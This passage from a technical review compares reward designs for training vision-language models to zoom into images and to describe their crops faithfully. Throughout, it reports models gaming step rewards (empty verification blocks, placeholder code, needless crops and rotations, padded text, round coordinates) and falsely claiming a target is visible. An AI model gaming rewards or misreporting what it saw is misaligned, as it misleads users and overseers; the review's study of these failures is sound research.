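| What the model does after the miss | Answerable from the whole picture | Answerable only from a crop |
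|---|---|---|
| Claims to see the target | +0.26 | −2.65 |
| Reports the miss and zooms again | −1.81 | +0.38 |

The tool bonus doesn't change these numbers, because every correct rollout receives it. An outcome reward doesn't score the description, but it favours the false claim on the first kind of question and honesty on the second.

The rise may have another cause. Once most crops contain the target, "I can see it" usually accompanies a right answer, so the model may also say it when a crop misses the target. Zhao and colleagues' replication isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because it tracks one training run with one set of questions and one reward.

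### Choosing questions on which a crop still helps

If the questions are the problem, the remedy is to keep training on questions that need a crop. Zhao and colleagues built about 13,000 such questions from large pictures. A segmentation model finds objects no bigger than 64 by 64 pixels, and a multimodal model writes questions about their details. The researchers reject questions that have an ambiguous target or that the multimodal model can guess without the picture. Each remaining question comes with the correct crop, or two crops if it concerns two objects.

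At each training step, the current model answers candidate questions several times with the whole picture alone, and several times with the whole picture and the correct crop. It can't make calls in either condition. A question enters training only if:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole picture alone ≥ *δ*

Here *δ* is a minimum improvement greater than zero. Zhao and colleagues don't report its value, so the example below assumes 0.25, with eight attempts in each condition:

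| Question | Right from the whole picture | Right with the crop | Difference | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering on a distant van, early in training | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.625 | yes |
| The same question, later in training | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.125 | no |
| Colour of a large bus | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | no |
| A sign too blurred to read even when enlarged | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | no |

Unlike a filter applied once, this method drops the van question when the model no longer needs the crop, as the second row shows. Because the crop is supplied, the rule measures whether the evidence is useful, not whether the model can find it. During training, the model receives only the picture and the question and must choose its own crops.

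Over the 40 training steps, 22.6% of the checked questions passed. The rate stayed between 17.9% and 27.9%, so the supply of useful questions didn't run out.

The rule depends on a good estimate of how well the model can answer without zooming. A model that zooms on every question gets little practice at answering directly, so the estimate could be too low. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an adaptiveness reward for right answers given without zooming. It applies only if at least six of the 12 rollouts on a question are right and at least three are right without zooming. A right answer earns 0.9 points, and the adaptiveness reward adds 0.2.

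For example, suppose five rollouts are right without a call, four are right with a call and three are wrong. Leaving out the format reward, which is the same for all, the advantages are +0.77, +0.32 and −1.70 respectively. The reward favors correct answers without a call, the reverse of DeepEyes's tool bonus, so it could cause the reverse problem and make the model stop zooming altogether. When Zhao and colleagues kept the reward but removed the selection, the model was making calls in fewer than 1% of rollouts by step 24. With both the reward and the selection, it was still making calls in 88.8% of rollouts at the end of training.

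### What made the descriptions accurate

FaithTwI also had a cold start of 1,000 examples. In some, the model answers directly or zooms in correctly. In others, the first crop misses the target and a better one follows, or the model searches and concludes that the question is unanswerable. After each crop, the example text describes what the crop shows and states whether the target is fully visible, partly visible or not visible, which is the statement the audit checks.

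The following versions each lack part of the method. HaloQuest is a benchmark of visual hallucination, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | False negatives | False positives | Recognition accuracy | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | HaloQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| No adaptiveness reward | 9.8 | 4.9 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 56.7 |
| No selection or adaptiveness reward | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 | 90.1 | 71.9 | 62.0 |
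| No unanswerable questions | 13.3 | 3.7 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 74.6 | 31.7 |
| No cold start | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 | 88.0 | 73.3 | 34.2 |

The cold start has by far the largest effect. Without it, the model describes nearly every absent target as visible, even though it was trained on questions selected because cropping helped. Selecting questions this way and adding the adaptiveness reward together raise recognition accuracy by only 2.6 points, about the size of the sampling error with V\*'s 191 questions.

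These results weaken the theory that unsuitable questions cause false claims. Suitable questions didn't prevent false claims in a model without a cold start, and ordinary selection from the same pool did little harm to a model with one. Questions may still matter over longer training, since FaithTwI trained for 40 steps, half as many as DeepEyes. The version without selection also used the new questions about tiny objects, many of which presumably needed a crop anyway. When Zhao and colleagues switched to DeepEyes's questions, the model stopped making tool calls, so it had hardly any crops to describe.

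FaithTwI's instructions also help, because they tell the model to examine the zoomed image and check it for the detail the model was looking for. The other models used their own prompts, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. But an instruction to check is evidently not enough, since the version without a cold start had it too.

Training a model on examples of recovering from a bad crop isn't enough to make it describe its misses accurately. Most of the image examples in Pixel Reasoner's cold start contained at least one bad crop followed by a correction, but the finished model still made false claims about most of the crops that missed the target. FaithTwI's examples may work better because they state explicitly whether the target is visible, or because its later training did less to undo their effect. Testing FaithTwI right after the cold start would help show which explanation is correct,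 but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

The HaloQuest results depend heavily on the unanswerable questions, which made up only 7.5% of the synthesised set. The program created them by hiding the relevant part of a picture, for instance by blurring it. It also made the same kinds of edits to irrelevant parts of other pictures, so that the model couldn't treat every visible edit as a sign that the question had no answer. Leaving out the unanswerable questions lowered the HaloQuest score by 39 points but recognition accuracy by only three, which suggests that declining to answer and describing a crop correctly are different skills.

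The last row of the table also shows that a benchmark score is a poor measure of whether a model's descriptions are accurate. Without the cold start, false claims rose from 2.2% to 96.3%, while accuracy on V\* fell by 2.1 points, or four questions.

### An accurate description doesn't prove that the crop was used

FaithTwI seems to benefit from its crops. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it, while a version trained and tested without the tool scored 70.6%. With 200 questions, gaps of six or seven points are only just larger than chance would produce. On ZoomBench, FaithTwI scored 56.8% and the version trained without the tool scored 51.0%. The model also nearly always zooms again after a crop misses its target, so what it sees in a crop affects what it does next.

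CodeV shows why reacting to a crop isn't enough. Hou and colleagues replaced all of its returned images on V\* with random crops and counted what changed:

| Model | Reasoning text changed | Later calls changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops. Its reasoning depends on them much more than that of the other two models, although some of the difference could be variation between attempts, since they report no repeat runs with unchanged crops. But CodeV's answer stayed the same in more than nine cases out of ten, and it often got there by switching to reasoning in text or answering directly. Its text can also depend on a crop and still be wrong about it, as the 87.9% of denied targets shows.

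A model can extract the relevant evidence from an image and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes this process failure from a perceptual failure, in which the model doesn't extract the evidence. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the details needed for an answer can remain recoverable from a model but have little influence on whether it revises that answer.

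The presence and absence audit scores only the description, so it would miss a process failure. Visual Evidence Gain measures how much a crop's content moves the model towards the right option, but not whether the description is true. DeepEyes does badly on both measures. Zhao and colleagues report only the audit results for FaithTwI, and they didn't test whether its answer changes when a crop contradicts the whole picture.

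## Rewards for zooming, and how models exploit them

CodeV's training rewarded it for cropping the target, but when a crop shows the target, the model usually answers that the target isn't visible. Since September 2025, the developers of several systems, including CodeV, have rewarded the steps of a rollout as well as the answer. Most of these step rewards score a visible property of a tool call, such as whether the crop contains the target.

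This approach can't detect whether the model used the crop. Suppose that two rollouts on the helmet question both crop the rider's head and answer "white". In one, the model read the colour from the crop. In the other, it had settled on white from its first view and would have given the same answer after any crop. Both rollouts get the same outcome reward because their answers match, and the same reward for good crops because their crops match, so the sum of the two rewards is also the same. To distinguish the rollouts, a reward has to compare what the model did with what it would have done given different evidence.

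Rewarding good crops can still help indirectly, because a model can't use evidence it never receives. But it also gives the model a reward it can earn without looking. Look-Back's empty verification blocks and DeepEyesV2's code blocks full of placeholder comments both earned a bonus.

### CodeV: a judge for each crop

Hou and colleagues began by measuring how often earlier models' crops showed anything relevant. They gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether any object from the question was clearly visible. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops met this test. Among rollouts that answered correctly on V\*, only 57% of DeepEyes's and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's passed.

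CodeV's reward builds a similar check into training:

reward = *λ*<sub>acc</sub> × answer score + *λ*<sub>tool</sub> × average crop score

Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scores each crop on whether it offers useful evidence for the question. It doesn't see the reasoning or the code, so the model being trained can't use them to argue for a high score. It also gives lower scores to very large or cluttered crops, which would otherwise be an easy way to include the target. The answer has more weight than the crops. If the weights are 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the crops, for example, a right answer earns 1.5 after one good crop and 1.25 after one bad and one good crop, while a wrong answer after a good crop still earns 0.5.

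The judge gives credit for a crop that shows only one of several relevant objects. If the question is whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle, a crop of the dog alone can earn the reward even though it does not show where the bicycle is. Hou and colleagues also report that, without a cold start, the model either exploited the tool reward when it was easy to get or stopped writing code once they added penalties.

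By the paper's measure, CodeV's crops were better than those of DeepEyes. On V\*, CodeV gave a right answer and made at least one relevant crop on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes. But both models answered 84.8% correctly, so the better crops didn't lead to more right answers. On HR-Bench 8K, the shares with both a right answer and a relevant crop were only 13.3% for CodeV and 6.7% for DeepEyes.

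The measure is also close to what the training rewarded. When Zhao and colleagues had people check the models' first crops, those from CodeV showed the target hardly more often than those from DeepEyes. They also found that switching on the zoom tool raised CodeV's accuracy by only 3.0 points on V\* and 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K.

The fairest test of the reward itself compares CodeV with a model trained from the same cold start but rewarded only for accuracy. That model drifted towards reasoning in text alone. It averaged 67.5% on perception benchmarks and 51.2% on reasoning benchmarks, while CodeV averaged 69.7% and 54.2%. The gain was at least as large on the reasoning benchmarks, many of them mathematical, where crops should matter less, so better cropping is unlikely to explain all of it.

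### Paying for overlap with the right box

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Illusion to Intention*, treat each zoom as part of the model's reasoning, a "visual rationale", rather than as an optional tool. Their training questions come with a reference box around the evidence, so a program can score each crop by its overlap (IoU) with that box:

crop reward = *b* × (+1 if IoU is above a threshold, −1 if below) + a bonus that grows with further overlap

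The program averages this over the crops in a rollout, subtracts a penalty for too many crops and adds the result to the rewards for accuracy and format. A rollout without crops gets a crop reward of zero.

This can teach a model to stop zooming. If a share *p* of its crops clear the threshold, the average crop reward before any bonus is (2*p* − 1) × *b*, which is negative when fewer than half succeed. The starting model's crops hit the evidence on V\* only 28.2% of the time. At that rate, each crop would reduce its reward by about 0.44*b* on average, while answering directly carries no penalty.

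The experiments fit this arithmetic. The model went back to answering without crops when the threshold was a strict 0.5, but kept zooming when it was a lenient 0.2, and 75.5% of its crops then hit the evidence. The final model, ViRL, was trained with a threshold that started lenient and became stricter, and it reached 87.3% with about one crop per question. Rewarding the model just for zooming raised the number of crops but not their quality.

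ViRL also gives a well-placed crop more credit than a badly placed one in a successful rollout, and a smaller penalty in a failed one. Without this adjustment, 78.2% of crops hit the evidence.

ViRL answered 90.4% of V\* questions correctly. A version trained without the crop reward stopped zooming and still scored 87.6%. Learning to aim its crops well therefore helped the model answer about five more of the 191 questions.

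Overlap may also be the wrong thing to reward, because it is only a rough guide to whether a crop is useful. On the muffin and chihuahua grids in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, the models' accuracy correlated much less strongly with IoU (0.53) than with how much of the target their crops covered.

### Cropping on after the answer is found

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained a family of models called CodeVision to crop, rotate and flip pictures by writing code. Each training question lists the operations it requires, if any. The reward is:

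reward = outcome reward + strategy reward − 0.5 × penalties

The strategy reward gives credit once for each required rotation or flip. For a required crop, it gives credit for any improvement in IoU over the best crop so far. It also adds a smaller bonus for optional operations, such as raising the contrast, when rollouts that use them succeed more often or when the answer is right.

Suppose a sign is legible in the model's first crop, which has an IoU of 0.2 with the reference box. Three more crops raise the IoU to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The four crops earn 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. A model that answers after the first crop gives up 0.5 points, half the value of a right answer.

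Guo and colleagues observed this behaviour in training, where models kept cropping for tiny gains in IoU long after they had the answer. Models also rotated pictures that were already upright, or tried 90°, 180° and 270° in turn, so that they were sure to try the required rotation. In one published rollout, the first rotation put the picture upright, but the model kept rotating it, spoiled it and answered wrongly.

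Three penalties target these habits. One applies if a rollout makes at least two more calls than the question requires, and another if the model rotates or flips a picture that needs no operation. The third applies to a right answer that relied on a crop with an IoU below 0.1. In the example, the third crop now earns 0.1 but incurs a penalty of 0.5. However, each penalty applies once or not at all, so a fourth crop earns another 0.1 with no further penalty.

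The penalties made a large difference to accuracy, in percent:

| 7-billion-parameter model | V\* | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.6 | 18.1 |
| Full reward | 83.7 | 60.1 |
| No strategy reward | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| No penalties | 71.2 | 55.9 |

Guo and colleagues built MVToolBench from questions about tiny text in pictures they had rotated or flipped, so most questions need at least two operations. The strategy reward helped on this benchmark even without penalties. On V\*, where pictures are upright, the model trained with the strategy reward but no penalties did worse than both the model trained without the strategy reward and the untrained model. An exploitable bonus can therefore help on tasks that need the rewarded operations but hurt performance on other tasks.

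### Comparing a crop with a worse one

*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* rewards a crop for the information it gives the model, which comes closer to rewarding its use. After a rollout with a right answer, the training program takes a different crop from the same picture, called a negative. It then checks how probable the text that the model wrote after zooming would have been with each crop:

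crop reward = tanh(Σ log(2*p*<sub>i</sub> ÷ (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>i</sub>)))

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token *i* with the real crop, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is its probability with the negative. The method also limits very negative terms, which the formula leaves out. The reward is 0 if the crop makes no difference, and tanh keeps it below 1. The program multiplies the reward by 0.1 and adds it to the point for a right answer.

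In effect, this is a small crop-replacement test on every successful rollout that zooms. But the program only rescores the existing text and doesn't let the model write a new answer from the negative. Because the formula sums over tokens, the model can also increase its reward by writing more. If each token has a probability of 0.55 with the real crop and 0.45 with the negative, the reward is 0.74 for ten tokens and 0.96 for twenty.

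The choice of negatives affects how well the reward works. Easy negatives don't overlap the real crop, while hard ones partly overlap it. The study uses easy negatives for the first 30% of training, then gradually raises the overlap to an IoU of 0.175. It compares the resulting model with one trained only on easy negatives. The comparison uses a question from HR-Bench 4K about the colour of a backpack carried by a man in a yellow shirt, where the relevant region fills 0.2% of the picture.

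The model trained with hard negatives writes that it needs a closer look. Its crop covers 0.79% of the picture, so the relevant region fills about a quarter of the crop. The model then correctly answers "blue".

The model trained only on easy negatives writes that the backpack is black before it zooms. It also writes that the man is facing the camera and that the backpack is clearly visible on his back. Its crop covers 20.95% of the picture, so the relevant region fills only about 1% of the crop. The model then writes that the zoomed image shows a black backpack, and gives the wrong answer.

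Both crops contain the whole relevant region, so a reward that checked only for its presence would reward both. Easy negatives encourage the behaviour of the model that was wrong because they show a completely different part of the picture, so text that repeats "man", "yellow shirt" and "black backpack" fits even a poor crop of the man better than it fits the negatives. The study recorded no case of this model changing its first guess after zooming. Its text after the crop also grew longer late in training, as the formula would encourage.

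Two other model families, InternVL and Gemma, learned another exploit, which was to request inaccurate boxes with round coordinates, such as 100, 100, 400, 400. The negative had its own coordinates, usually non-round, so the models' later text could depend on the digits in the call instead of the image. The researchers fixed this by keeping the original coordinates in the negative and changing only the returned image.

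With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method averaged 75.4% over four benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the version with only easy negatives. But the method is sensitive to the final overlap, and raising it from 0.175 to 0.2 lowered the average to 65.5%. A simple bonus like the one in DeepEyes averaged 74.8% and did better than the full method on the muffin and chihuahua grids (86.6% against 83.7% on questions about one numbered cell). The model needs the crop to answer questions about crowded grids, so it can learn something useful even from a crude reward for zooming.

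Rewarding informative crops also didn't teach the model when not to zoom. On very large pictures of a single muffin or chihuahua, a version with further training zoomed in 99% of the time, nearly always on the number printed in the corner. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 81% for a version first trained with a curiosity reward. When the researchers added a small penalty for each tool call, the model stopped zooming entirely.

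### Credit for a single call

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, compare the model's answer before a call with its answer afterwards. Just before the call runs, the training program makes the model give a short answer, and it does so again once the model has reasoned about the result. A right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so:

value of the call = score after − score before

They add this value to the training with a small weight (0.15) and also use it to decide which parts of the rollout get credit or blame for the final answer:

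| Answer before the call | Answer after | Value | Credit or blame for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | credit for the whole rollout |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | blame for the call and later text only |
| Right | Right | 0 | credit for the earlier reasoning only |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | blame for the earlier reasoning only |

Feng and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. This gives a reward of 2 when the model already has the right answer before zooming and 0 when it finds the answer only by zooming. The model learned to write its answer early, and its training accuracy rose quickly but ended below that of plain GRPO. It averaged 67.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 72.0% for the full method and 70.0% for a version without the rules in the last column.

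Subtracting removes this incentive but creates the opposite one. A model that can already answer correctly gets 0 if it does so before the call and +2 if it writes a wrong answer first and corrects it afterwards. Ding and colleagues found this exploit when they rewarded self-correction. The small weight limits the incentive here, and Feng and colleagues don't report the exploit. A reward for changing the answer when the crop changes would have a similar weakness, because a model could earn it by answering wrongly after a bad crop, even if its first view was enough to answer correctly.

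The value also reflects the effect of everything between the two answers, including the text of the call and the reasoning after it. If a useless crop prompts the model to think longer and get the answer right, the call still earns +2. Visual Evidence Gain avoids this problem by comparing the real crop with a random one after the same call.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) instead corrects the credit for tool calls on a question whenever that credit would be negative overall. This should help keep the model calling tools, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the results.

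### Rewarding the model for saying it can't tell

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, change the picture itself. Their model writes the coordinates of the evidence as part of its response but receives no crop. It trains on the original pictures, on copies with the evidence masked (counterfactual images) and on copies with something irrelevant masked. The answer reward depends on which kind of picture the model received:

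| Picture | Right answer | Wrong answer | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or irrelevant part masked | +1 | 0 | penalty |
| Evidence masked | large penalty | penalty | reward |

When the evidence is visible, the model also earns a reward for boxes that overlap it and loses points for boxes that overlap irrelevant regions. The penalty for a right answer without evidence is unusual, since an ordinary outcome reward would credit that lucky guess. Masks over irrelevant regions are meant to keep the model from exploiting the reward by writing "unknown" whenever part of the picture is masked.

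On 1,500 test questions with evidence boxes drawn by people, DeFacto declined to answer 64.1% of the time when the evidence was masked and 61.4% when an unrelated picture replaced the original. DeepEyes declined 33.1% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. DeFacto therefore answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence. The comparison favours DeFacto because only its training rewarded "unknown". Xu and colleagues' tests may not have suited DeepEyes in general, since it scored 37.0% on a set of diagram questions where the model it was trained from scored 69.5%.

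DeFacto gave a right answer with the wrong evidence box on 5.6% of questions, about half as often as DeepEyes (11.0%). Its accuracy was 60.8% with the full method and 56.8% when Xu and colleagues trained it on the same three kinds of pictures without the rewards for masked evidence and box placement. They removed both rewards together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Which designs were tested by changing the evidence

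Only the developers of CodeV replaced the returned crops when testing their finished model:

| Design | What the step reward scores | Exploit, observed or possible | How the developers tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | whether a crop shows something relevant | cropping one relevant object and ignoring it (possible) | accuracy, relevance of crops, altered and removed crops |
| ViRL | overlap with a reference box | avoiding crops while most of them miss (observed) | accuracy, placement of crops |
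| CodeVision | required operations, gains in overlap | needless crops and rotations (observed) | accuracy |
| Contrastive curriculum | fit between later text and the crop | longer text, round coordinates (observed) | accuracy with and without the tool, coverage of the target |
| TACO | change in the answer after a call | wrong guess before the call (possible) | accuracy, speed |
| DeFacto | declining without evidence, box overlap | declining whenever part is masked (possible) | accuracy, placement of boxes, altered pictures |

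Hou and colleagues also masked the returned images, replaced them with noise or removed them. As with random crops, each change usually altered CodeV's reasoning text but rarely its final answer. Many V\* questions don't need a crop, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

Hou and colleagues credit their reward with making the reasoning sensitive to the crops. To establish that, they would need to run the same test on the model they trained with an accuracy-only reward and on the cold-start model that both were trained from. The sensitivity could come from the cold start, as the accurate descriptions in Zhao and colleagues' FaithTwI largely did.
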